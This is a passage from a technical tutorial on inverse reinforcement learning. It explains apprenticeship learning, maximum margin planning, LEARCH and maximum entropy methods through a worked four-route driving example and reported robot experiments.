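A learner that matches μ_E also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire avoid this by assuming that the designer knows the sign of every weight. They define each feature so that more of it is better, for example by rewarding the absence of collisions, and require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert:

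v* = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy do as badly as possible relative to the expert. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst, so the inner minimum is the smallest entry of μ(π) − μ_E. The learner could get zero by copying the expert, so v* is never negative. If v* is positive, the learner beats the expert under every allowed set of weights.

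Suppose we know that the driver dislikes both tolls and hills. The features become −toll and −hill, and the driver's vector becomes (−0.5, −0.25). A learner that always takes the plain route has the vector (0, 0), which is better by 0.5 on the first feature and 0.25 on the second. It therefore gains at least 0.25 per trip over the driver, and no policy can guarantee more, because the plain route already has no hills. This learner ignores the five trips on which the driver took another route. That is an improvement if those trips were a habit or a mistake, but not if the toll road has some benefit that the features leave out.

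Larger MDPs have too many policies for the learner to write down the whole game. Syed and Schapire use an algorithm for large games known as multiplicative weights. It starts with equal weights on all features and finds an optimal policy for them. It then compares that policy with the expert on every feature and updates each weight by

w_i ← w_i · β^(G_i),

where β is slightly below 1 and G_i is the policy's advantage on feature i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. After the update, the algorithm rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again. Features on which the policy is ahead of the expert lose weight to those on which it is behind, and the next MDP puts more emphasis on catching up there. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that gives each of the T policies the same probability.

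In every round, the new policy is optimal for the current weights, so its advantage over the expert under those weights is at least v*. Multiplicative weights guarantees that the opponent, averaged over all rounds, does almost as well as it would have with the best fixed weights. So for any fixed w, including the true one, the mixture's advantage over the expert is at least v* minus an error proportional to √(log k)/((1−γ)√T).

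The number of rounds therefore grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, it is about 17,000 rounds with 64 features and 28,000 with 1,000 features, for which Abbeel and Ng's bound is over a million. The number of rounds still grows with 1/ε², and Zahavy and colleagues point out in their Frank–Wolfe paper that methods of this kind can't improve on that rate.

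Syed and Schapire compared their multiplicative weights algorithm with the projection method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, having 1.1 per second. The projection method reproduced both the speed and the collision rate, while multiplicative weights kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection method copied this exactly, including the 2.23 collisions per second. With multiplicative weights, the car drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road.

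This second result did not depend on the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire also ran their algorithm without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero, and the car again drove at medium speed without crashing or leaving the road. The designer had supplied the knowledge that collisions are bad through the signs of the features.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* solves the same game with a single linear program. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the linear program took 80 seconds and the fastest version of multiplicative weights took 308 seconds. But the linear program can do worse than multiplicative weights when the expert is far from optimal. With one expert who cared only about speed, the average value over 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights was 8.25 for the expert, 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for multiplicative weights.

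Ties between policies are a likely cause, and the four-route example has one. A learner that takes the toll road on a quarter of its trips and the plain route on the rest has the same guaranteed advantage, 0.25, as one that always takes the plain route. The linear program maximises only the guarantee, so it may return either policy. Multiplicative weights chooses the plain route in every round, because that route is best whenever both weights are positive. Syed (2010) proves in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that, under certain technical assumptions, multiplicative weights finds strategies that also exploit an opponent's weaknesses, which helps when the true weights are not the worst possible ones.

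A designer who doesn't know the sign of a weight can include both the feature and its negative. If every feature has its negative on the list, v* is zero, because any difference from the expert counts as a loss under some allowed weights. The learner then goes back to mimicking the expert. Junca and Leiva let the designer supply something less definite than a sign, a rough guess at the whole reward. Their algorithm penalises rewards far from this guess, which helps it choose among the many that could explain an imperfect expert.

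## How does maximum margin planning learn costs from example paths?

Apprenticeship learning requires the expert to beat every policy on its list by the same margin, however similar that policy is to the expert's. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) made the margin depend on how much the two differ. They were working on outdoor robots, which plan by finding the lowest-cost path across a map where every cell has a cost. Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns those costs from example paths that a person draws on the map.

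### A margin that grows with the mistake

Each of the n training examples has a map with a start and a goal, the features of every move on that map, and a demonstrated path τ_i. The maps can differ, but one weight vector w must work for all of them. The designer chooses a loss L_i(τ), which measures how far a path τ departs from the demonstrated one. A natural choice is the number of cells that τ visits and τ_i does not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that paths close to the demonstration have only a small loss.

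Ideally, every path τ on every map would satisfy

w·f(τ_i) ≥ w·f(τ) + L_i(τ).

Without smoothing, a path with two wrong cells must score at least 2 below the demonstration, and a path with 200 wrong cells at least 200 below.

Any w that puts the demonstrated paths strictly ahead can satisfy these constraints if we scale it up enough, so the method looks for the smallest w that does. There may also be no such w. Each example therefore has a slack variable ζ_i, which permits a violation at a price:

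minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ζ_i over w and ζ, subject to

w·f(τ_i) + ζ_i ≥ max over τ of [w·f(τ) + L_i(τ)] for every example i.

The constant λ sets how much small weights matter relative to small violations. This is a quadratic program, but the maximum runs over an enormous number of paths. Linear programming duality removes it. The best achievable return equals the lowest starting value v that satisfies

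v(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + l_i(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action, where l_i(s, a) is the loss for taking action a in state s. The program then needs one linear constraint for each state-action pair in each example. A map with a million cells and eight moves from each cell contributes eight million constraints, so the program is impractical for large maps.

### A planner inside a loop

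At the optimum, each ζ_i is exactly as large as its constraint requires. Substituting that value leaves a function of w alone, known as the hinge-loss form:

c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ( max over τ of [w·f(τ) + L_i(τ)] − w·f(τ_i) ).

Each hinge term in the sum is at least as large as the loss of the path τ̂ that the planner would choose under w. Because τ̂ scores at least as well as the demonstration τ_i, w·f(τ̂) + L_i(τ̂) − w·f(τ_i) is at least L_i(τ̂). The hinge term is the maximum of this expression over all paths, so it is also at least L_i(τ̂). Lowering the hinge terms therefore lowers an upper bound on the planning error.

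The function is convex, but it has kinks where the best path switches from one to another. Ordinary gradient descent needs a gradient everywhere, so Ratliff and colleagues use subgradients. A subgradient at w is any vector g with c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for all w′. For a maximum of linear functions, the gradient of whichever function is currently largest is a subgradient. Let τ*_i be the best path under the loss-augmented reward w·φ(s, a) + l_i(s, a). Then

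g = λw + (1/n) Σᵢ ( f(τ*_i) − f(τ_i) ).

In an MDP with random transitions, we compare expected visit counts instead of single paths. The difference for one example becomes the sum of (ρ*_i(s, a) − ρ_i(s, a)) φ(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ*_i gives the expected visit counts of the best policy under the loss-augmented reward and ρ_i gives those of the demonstrated policy.

The algorithm starts at w = 0 and repeats five steps:

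1. Compute the reward of every move on every map under the current w, and add the loss.
2. Run a planner on each map to find the best path.
3. Count the features along the planned and demonstrated paths, and form g.
4. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.
5. If the planner needs positive costs, move w to the nearest weights that provide them.

Adding the loss makes wrong moves look better than they are. If the demonstrated path still scores best, it is better than every other path by the required margin once the loss is removed.

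Suppose, in the four-route example, that the driver took the plain route on seven days and the toll route on one, and that any wrong route has a loss of 1. At w = 0 all the wrong routes tie, so suppose the planner picks the route with both features for the plain trips and the plain route for the toll trip. The planner's feature counts then exceed the driver's by (0.75, 0.875) on average, so with α = 0.5 and a negligible λ the new weights are about (−0.38, −0.44). The toll route is now the best wrong alternative to the plain route, so the next update lowers only the toll weight, to −0.75.

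Because the loss is a sum over moves, step 2 is an ordinary planning problem with altered rewards. The update uses only the path that the planner returns, so any planner that solves the problem works. On a road map or grid, that can be Dijkstra's algorithm or A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining cost to avoid searching in unpromising directions. A* needs every move to have a positive cost, where cost is the reward with its sign flipped. If the features are non-negative, resetting any positive reward weight to zero keeps the learned costs from becoming negative, though they can still be zero.

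### Convergence and regret

With a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, Ratliff and colleagues show that the distance to the best weights w* satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αC²/λ,

where C is a limit on the length of the subgradients. The first term shrinks by a constant factor per round, but the second never goes away. If αλ = 0.01, it takes about 460 rounds to remove 99 percent of the first term. Halving α halves the second term and roughly doubles the number of rounds. Step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t do reach the minimum, only more slowly.

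The algorithm can also learn online, planning a path on each new map before seeing the correct one. For this setting, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, bound the total loss over T maps by

(total hinge loss of w*) + ‖w*‖ √(T(1 + ln T)),

where w* can be any fixed weights. The bound assumes features of length at most 1 and a λ chosen with T and ‖w*‖ in mind. If some w* of length 5 satisfies every margin, the first part is zero and the average loss per map is at most 0.16 after 10,000 maps and 0.02 after a million. The size of the maps does not appear in the bound. The 2006 paper attributes this to the scaled margin, and warns that a loss of 1 for every wrong path would give a much weaker bound that grows with the map.

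### Predicting paths instead of explaining them

Ratliff and colleagues argue that apprenticeship learning strongly assumes both that the expert acts almost optimally in the given MDP and that a learner can nearly match the expert's feature expectations. Their method is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function", so the weights are good if a planner that uses them draws the right path on a new map. They compare the difference between the two approaches to that between generative models, which describe how the data arose, and discriminative models, which only predict an output.

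Apprenticeship learning can return a mixture of policies, while MMP returns one deterministic policy for each map. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that on real problems there is almost never a single optimal policy with the demonstrated feature counts, because people are rarely optimal in the robot's model of the world. MMP's policy doesn't have to match the teacher's feature counts, so it loses the guarantee that comes with matching them. A path with a small loss may still be a poor one under the teacher's own preferences, for example if its one wrong cell contains a ditch and the loss function counts all cells equally.

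### Satellite images and laser scans

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP with A* on maps divided into square cells, with moves allowed to the eight neighbouring cells. The features in the first experiment were five colour classes from one satellite image, plus smoothed versions that included information about nearby cells. One demonstrated path followed a road, and another stayed hidden among the trees. Trained on only one of these paths, the planner followed roads or kept to the trees in a different part of the map, depending on which path it had learned from.

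The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter, with features such as elevation, reflectance and local shape. The learned paths often matched the teacher's on terrain not used in training. When they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Two alternatives did worse on the laser data. One was a classifier that predicted the next move from local features and the goal's distance and direction. It typically got 70 to 85 percent of moves right, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only about once in 90 attempts.

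The other alternative learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well, could revise the labels after watching the results, and had already seen MMP's cost maps. The resulting maps looked right, but the planned paths were significantly worse. A cost map can rank every type of ground correctly and still produce bad paths, because the choice between a short route over grass and a long one by road depends on the ratio of grass cost to road cost.

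Most of this evidence is pictures of typical paths. The only quantitative comparison of planning performance is a plot of held-out loss, in which MMP ends with a lower loss than the hand-labelled costs. The paper reports a far higher loss for the classifier than for either. These results are good evidence that the method can work, but they give little indication of how often it fails.

### When the demonstrations disagree

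Gammelli and colleagues write that with an imperfect expert, apprenticeship learning may return w = 0, while slack makes a "nontrivial and informative" reward possible. But slack still gives w = 0 for the original four-route driver, who made three plain trips, three toll trips, one hill trip and one trip with both a toll and a hill, if every wrong route has a loss of 1.

At w = 0, the hinge term of every trip is 1. Now take any other w, and let δ be the lead of its top-scoring route over the runner-up. A trip on any other route has a term of at least 1 + δ, since the top route scores at least δ more and also collects the loss of 1. A trip on the top route has a term of at least 1 − δ. If a share p of the trips used the top route, the average is at least

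(1 − p)(1 + δ) + p(1 − δ) = 1 + (1 − 2p)δ.

No route accounts for more than 3/8 of the trips, so the average is at least 1 + δ/4. No w can bring it below 1, and any non-zero w also adds a penalty for its length, so the minimum is at w = 0. A driver who splits eight trips evenly between plain and toll also gets w = 0, so the hill weight is zero even though this driver never went over the hill.

The driver with seven plain trips and one toll trip is different. Write the weights as (−a, −b), with a and b non-negative. A plain trip has the term max(0, 1 − a, 1 − b), and the toll trip has the term 1 + a, because the plain route beats it by a and collects the loss of 1. The average is

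(7/8) max(0, 1 − a, 1 − b) + (1/8)(1 + a).

Raising a and b together from 0 to 1 lowers the first part seven times as fast as it raises the second. Beyond 1, the first part is already zero, and a larger a only adds to the second. So a = 1 and b is at least 1, and the penalty on length makes b = 1. As λ approaches 0, the weights approach (−1, −1), and in this example they equal (−1, −1) once λ is 3/8 or less. Slack here treats the toll trip as an exception, as Gammelli and colleagues describe. But five plain trips and three toll trips also give (−1, −1) for small λ, so the weights show which route was more common but not by how much.

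The same threshold holds in general. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, restate a 2007 theorem about the multiclass support vector machine, which uses this hinge loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it is guaranteed to find the most probable class only if that class always has a probability above one half. They note that this condition is much harder to satisfy when the outputs are structured objects such as sequences, because there are exponentially many of them. The regret bound also gives no useful guarantee for the original driver, because the hinge loss of any fixed weights averages at least 1 per trip and no planner can have a loss above 1.

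A different loss can remove the problem. Suppose the loss is the number of features on which two routes differ. The objective then splits into one part for tolls and one for hills. Four trips had a toll and four did not, so the toll weight is 0. Six of the eight trips avoided the hill, so for small λ the hill weight is −1. These weights describe the driver well. But the designer has to find such a loss, and Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) prove in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that the max-margin approach is consistent only for a highly restricted class of losses, which includes distances between points on a tree.

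*Learning to Search* justifies slack for a different kind of data. It assumes that examples are optimal or slightly suboptimal, and slack absorbs the small errors. The teacher usually draws one deliberate path per map, so the same choice rarely comes up twice with different answers. The paper also acknowledges that many human examples are bad enough to harm learning. Suppose a teacher gives an obstacle in open grass an unnecessarily wide berth. Cutting the corner has a lower total cost as long as grass has any positive cost. The updates therefore keep lowering the cost of grass, which can worsen the fit to other examples where the teacher avoided grass for good reason.

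They offer two remedies. The first rescales the visit counts of the planned and demonstrated paths to the same length before comparing them, so excess length alone no longer pushes costs down. The second replaces the demonstrated path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it. Both reduced the loss on validation paths, provided the corridor wasn't too wide. However, the corridor makes the objective non-convex, and neither remedy helps when a driver divides trips between routes that are far apart.

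### Learning features by boosting

A linear cost can also fail because the features are too crude. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave linear MMP a grayscale aerial image and five blurred copies of it. The best weighted sum it found was a nearly uniform cost map, so the planner drove almost straight to the goal.

MMPBoost, an extension of maximum margin planning, adds new features as it learns. After fitting the weights, it runs the planner on the loss-augmented map and collects the feature vectors of the cells on the planned and demonstrated paths. It then trains a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's output on every cell becomes a new feature, and the process repeats. On the aerial image, the first new feature was largely a road detector, and the planned paths followed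 the demonstrated ones much more closely.

Ratliff and colleagues also trained MMPBoost on 301 short stretches of driving by a human operator. Within a few rounds, it had a lower average loss than a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. However, the comparison gave MMPBoost an advantage, because it started from the engineers' own features and the reported loss is on the 301 training examples.

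LEARCH (for "learning to search"), a later and simpler version, adjusts the logarithm of the cost, raising it at feature vectors along the planned path and lowering it along the demonstrated one. A regression method, such as a linear function or a neural network, extends these corrections to the rest of the feature space. Exponentiating the result keeps every cost positive, as A* requires, and allows a much wider range of costs. Even with a linear function inside the exponential, LEARCH learned the teacher's behaviour from smoothed grayscale images within six iterations, where linear MMP again defaulted to the shortest path.

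When a cell's cost is nonlinear in its features, a path's feature counts no longer determine its cost. Suppose a cell costs exp(φ₁ + φ₂). A path through cells with features (1, 1) and (0, 0) costs about 8.4, while a path through (1, 0) and (0, 1) costs about 5.4, although both have feature counts (1, 1). A learner given only the counts could not distinguish these paths. MMP and LEARCH can switch to nonlinear costs because they work with the paths themselves.

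LEARCH also has the strongest field evidence. The six-wheeled robot Crusher used cost maps that LEARCH learned from overhead data on more than 600 km of officially monitored autonomous driving. On validation paths drawn by a team member who hadn't worked directly on the overhead costs, the average loss was 0.551 with a learned map and 0.675 with a hand-tuned one. Ratliff and colleagues also sent the robot over two courses with different maps and added up the cost of the ground it crossed, as estimated from its onboard sensor data.

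| Course | Cost map | Distance (km) | Speed (m/s) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 |
| First | hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 |
| Second | learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 |
| Second | hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 |
| Second | none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 |

With the learned maps, the robot drove slightly further but faster, and the total cost was 23 percent lower on the first course and 15 percent lower on the second. Two courses are a small sample, and the onboard system that did the scoring had taken years to engineer by hand.

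## How does maximum entropy choose among the distributions that match?

For the driver with the eight mixed trips, maximum margin planning returns w = 0, while apprenticeship learning returns one of two different mixtures, depending on which route its list starts with. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a method that avoids both problems. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations, but choose the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that meet it. Their derivation is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map. When outcomes are random, a different kind of entropy is needed.

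### The most spread-out match

The entropy of a distribution p over paths is

H(p) = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ),

where the sum runs over all paths. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A driver who always takes the same path has an entropy of zero, and one who chooses evenly among N paths has an entropy of ln N, the highest possible. For four routes, that is 1.386 nats. With γ = 1, the problem becomes:

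maximise H(p) over p, subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1.

The four-route example is small enough to solve directly. Let x be the share of trips on the route with both a toll and a hill. To match the driver's vector (0.5, 0.25), the toll route must have a share of 0.5 − x, the hill route 0.25 − x and the plain route 0.25 + x. So x can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The ends of this range are the two mixtures that apprenticeship learning found, and entropy is highest exactly halfway between them.

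| | plain | toll | hill | both | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.040 |
| x = 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.255 |
| x = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.040 |

At x = 0.125, a quarter of the trips with a toll go over the hill, and so do a quarter of the trips without one. The feature expectations don't show whether the driver tends to combine tolls with hills, and the highest-entropy distribution treats tolls and hills as independent.

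The maximum entropy distribution also equals the driver's actual record of 3, 3, 1 and 1 trips, but only because tolls and hills happen to be independent in that record. A driver with four plain trips, two with only a toll and two with both a toll and a hill has the same feature expectations, so maximum entropy would choose the same distribution.

### Where the reward comes from

Larger problems need Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to maximise a function under constraints. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it. Write w for the vector of multipliers on the feature constraints and ν for the multiplier on the total probability. The Lagrangian is

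−Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − μ_E) + ν(Σ p(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + ν = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives exp(w·f(τ)) times a constant that is the same for all paths. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the constant:

p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ)).

Z(w) is the partition function. Since entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, there is only one maximum.

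The exponent w·f(τ) is the return of the path under a linear reward with weights w. The multipliers are therefore reward weights, even though the original problem had only a vector to match and no reward. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of return is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The scale of the weights now matters too, because doubling w makes the best path more likely without changing which path is best.

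Transport economists derive the same formula from a model of how travellers choose paths, which *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) traces to work from the 1970s. In this model, a traveller picks the path with the highest value of w·f(τ) plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow the type I extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. We can therefore read the maximum entropy model as describing a driver who tries to maximise reward but misjudges each route a little, or has reasons that the features leave out.

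### Fitting the weights

It remains to find the w for which the expectations match. Suppose we simply choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths is

L(w) = w·μ_E − ln Z(w),

and differentiating ln Z(w) gives the average of f(τ) under the model. So the gradient of L is

μ_E − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. It is zero exactly when the two match, which means that maximum likelihood and maximum entropy have the same solution. L is also concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, state the equivalence for distributions in general. Researchers still use it: *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025)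 relies on it for the routes of Tokyo commuters, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the same linear model and the same gradient.

In the four-route example, the partition function factors into one part per feature:

Z(w) = (1 + exp(w_toll)) (1 + exp(w_hill)).

The share of trips with a toll is exp(w_toll)/(1 + exp(w_toll)). Setting it to 0.5 gives w_toll = 0. Setting the corresponding share for hills to 0.25 gives w_hill = −ln 3, or about −1.10. According to these weights, the driver doesn't care about tolls, and a route with a hill is a third as likely as the same route without one.

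Gradient ascent reaches the same answer step by step. At w = 0, all four routes are equally likely and the model's expectations are (0.5, 0.5), so the first gradient is (0, −0.25). The toll weight stays at 0 throughout. After ten steps of size 1, the hill weight is −0.99, and 27 percent of the model's trips go over the hill.

Maximum entropy's weights also reflect how strong a preference is. One driver makes seven plain trips and one toll trip, and another makes five plain and three toll. Maximum margin planning gives both drivers the weights (−1, −1), while maximum entropy gives toll weights of −ln 7 ≈ −1.95 for the first and −0.51 for the second. However, neither driver goes over the hill, and no finite weight makes the probability of a hill exactly zero, so both drivers' hill weights fall towards minus infinity for as long as the algorithm runs.

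Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem when they fitted a highway driving model to a single demonstration. They capped every weight at 500 in absolute value, and the weights grew until they reached the cap. Audiffren and colleagues warn that plain maximum entropy can then overfit and perform worse.

### Why prefer the highest entropy?

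Ziebart and colleagues justify the choice with a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Any other matching distribution favours some paths over others in ways that the feature expectations don't justify. For example, the mixture with x = 0.25 never uses the hill route by itself. That could be true of the driver, but the vector (0.5, 0.25) gives no evidence for it.

A second justification makes no appeal to what is warranted. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution q over paths, and then pays −ln q(τ) for whichever path the driver takes. This payment is the log loss, and it is large when the forecaster thought the path unlikely. An adversary chooses the driver's true distribution p, subject only to the feature expectations being μ_E. If the forecaster announces the maximum entropy distribution, the expected payment is

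−Σ p(τ) ln q(τ) = ln Z(w) − w·Σ p(τ) f(τ) = ln Z(w) − w·μ_E.

The expected loss is therefore the same for every p the adversary can choose. For our driver, it is 1.255 nats per trip as long as half the trips have a toll and a quarter have a hill. If the forecaster announces anything other than the maximum entropy distribution, the adversary can make that distribution the true one. The expected loss then exceeds 1.255 nats, because only announcing the true distribution minimizes it. If the forecaster announces the mixture with x = 0.25, a single trip on the hill route would make the loss infinite.

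The maximum entropy distribution therefore has the lowest worst-case log loss. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) credits this result to Grünwald and Dawid and extends it to actions that an agent takes one at a time. The guarantee is about predicting paths. It doesn't show that the driver has the preferences in w, and it assumes that the feature expectations are known exactly.

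### Allowing for uncertain averages

In practice, the observed averages are not exact. Over eight trips, the observed share of hills has a standard error of about 0.15, so a true share of 0.4 would be unsurprising. Dudík and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated the ranges of bird species from sightings, often a hundred or fewer. Their outcomes were the cells of a map, and their features came from climate and terrain data. They note that a feature's sample average almost never equals its true expectation, so exact matching almost always rules out the true distribution. With one feature for every possible temperature threshold, exact matching would confine a species to the temperatures at which someone had already seen it.

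The remedy is to let each expectation miss its target by up to a tolerance ε_j:

|Σ p(τ) f_j(τ) − μ̂_j| ≤ ε_j for every feature j,

where μ̂_j is the observed average. Going through the Lagrange multipliers again leaves the exponential form unchanged but adds a penalty to the likelihood. The weights now maximise

w·μ̂_E − ln Z(w) − Σ ε_j |w_j|.

This is L1 regularisation, which many statisticians use simply because it keeps weights small and sets many to zero. Here the penalty on each weight represents the uncertainty in that feature's average. If a feature is within its tolerance when its weight is zero, the weight stays at zero. Otherwise the weight grows only until the gap shrinks to ε_j.

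With a tolerance of 0.15, the model for our driver sends 40 percent of trips over the hill, and the hill weight shrinks from −1.10 to −0.41. With a tolerance of 0.25 or more, the weight is zero, because a model with no preference about the hill then matches the data closely enough. The two drivers who never went over the hill get a finite hill weight of −1.73 at a tolerance of 0.15, because the model can send 15 percent of their trips that way.

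Dudík and colleagues also proved that the method works well with many features. For k features between 0 and 1 and m samples, with high probability, the expected log loss exceeds that of the best weights w* by at most order ‖w*‖₁ √(ln k / m). Going from 22 features to 22,000 increases this bound by a factor of only 1.8. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights by exponentiated gradient descent, which has a similar effect on them.

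### Two passes instead of a list of paths

Computing the gradient requires an average over all paths, and even a small map has too many to list. A square grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, but only 441 junctions. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the average in two passes over the states.

The backward pass starts from the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(return) over all paths from state s to the destination. Each such path consists of a first action a, which leads to some state s′, and a path from there. So

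Z(destination) = 1,

Z(s, a) = exp(w·φ(s, a)) Z(s′),

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), summed over the actions available in s.

The probability of an action is then π(a | s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s). If we multiply these probabilities along a path, each Z(s′) in a numerator cancels the denominator at the next step, leaving exp(w·f(τ))/Z(s₀), the maximum entropy probability of the path. A single stationary policy therefore reproduces the whole distribution without a mixture.

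Suppose our driver first chooses between a toll road and a free road, and then between a hill and a flat road. With w = (0, −ln 3), the second junction has Z = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the driver goes over the hill with probability (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4. Each action at the first junction contributes 4/3 to Z there, so the driver takes the toll road half the time, and the first junction has Z = 4/3 + 4/3 = 8/3.

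Taking logarithms turns the recursion into

ln Z(s) = ln Σ exp(w·φ(s, a) + ln Z(s′)).

This is soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions in ordinary value iteration with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Tran and colleagues show that the same recursion underlies recursive logit, a route-choice model from transport research that treats a trip as a series of choices between road links. Working with logarithms also keeps a computer from rounding very small weights to zero, such as the weight of a path with a return of −800.

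The forward pass starts with one visit to the start state. It splits each state's visits among its roads in proportion to π(a | s), and adds up the visits that arrive in each state. The result is the model's occupancy measure, which gives its feature expectations. Subtracting these expectations from μ_E gives the gradient.

A map with loops has infinitely many paths, so Z can be infinite. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even if every reward is negative. Suppose two loops leave a junction and return to it, each with a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, each with a weight of exp(−0.5n), so their total weight is about 1.21ⁿ, which grows without limit. The sum over n converges only if each loop's reward is below −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. If the demonstrated trips end, Z is always finite at the final reward weights w, but it may be infinite at the reward weights tried during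 fitting. For example, w = 0 gives every path a weight of 1, so on a map with loops the fitting has to start somewhere else.

### An error in the published algorithm

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the algorithm printed in the 2008 paper can compute the wrong feature expectations. They report that the algorithm's original authors confirmed it was only approximate. A revised version from 2010 has the same fault.

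Their counterexample is a task in which the start state and every later state are uniformly random whatever the agent does. The published forward pass gives every state the same expected number of visits, regardless of the reward. But the model makes paths with high returns more likely, so states with high rewards should receive more visits. The error arises because the published pass uses the task's own start and transition probabilities, while the model also weights them by the rewards that follow. The two passes described above are exact when outcomes are certain and each trip has a known start and destination, because there are then no start or transition probabilities to reweight.

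The corrected algorithm gives each state two totals at each step t. The first, α_t(s), is the weight of all path beginnings that reach s at step t, including their start and transition probabilities. The second, β(s), is the weight of all the ways to finish a path from s in the steps that remain. The probability that a path goes from s to s′ by action a at step t is then

α_t(s) · T(s′ | s, a) · exp(w·φ(s, a)) · β(s′) / Z.

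Dividing by Z only at the end lets the rewards influence every part of the path. Demonstrations of different lengths normally require a separate backward pass for each length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by padding the shorter paths with a dummy state that has no exit and gives no reward. On an 8-by-8 grid, the padding made the algorithm about a hundred times faster.

The correction made a large difference on Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent slips at random on a 4 by 4 grid of ice. Snoswell and colleagues learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, planned with it, and added up the loss in value over all starting states. This total averaged 55 with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 version and 597 with the 2010 version.

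They also fitted the model to taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments where the outcome of each turn is certain but the starting points vary. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm did about ten times worse than predicting the shortest route, measured by the share of the distance that matched.

### Why not model each turn separately?

A simpler way to allow for imperfect drivers is to make each action's probability exponential in its value:

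π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the best possible path. This action-based model appeared in two papers of 2007, one by Ramachandran and Amir and one by Neu and Szepesvári. It looks much like the maximum entropy policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(w·φ(s, a) + ln Z(s′)). The difference is that Q* counts only the best continuation, while ln Z takes account of how many good continuations there are.

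Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three paths from A to B that have the same return. Paths 1 and 2 leave A by the same road and separate later, while path 3 leaves by a different road. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the two roads out of A have the same Q*, so each gets 50 percent. Path 3 therefore gets 50 percent, and paths 1 and 2 get 25 percent each. The action-based model gives the same paths different probabilities on the return trip.

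Researchers who model sequences call this effect label bias. The action-based model divides probability separately at each junction, so a path that passes through many branches loses probability at every one. The best path may therefore not be the most likely. If path 3 has a return of −0.1 and the other two have returns of 0, the model still gives path 3 a probability of 48 percent and the others 26 percent each. This model is also harder to fit because its likelihood can have several local maxima.

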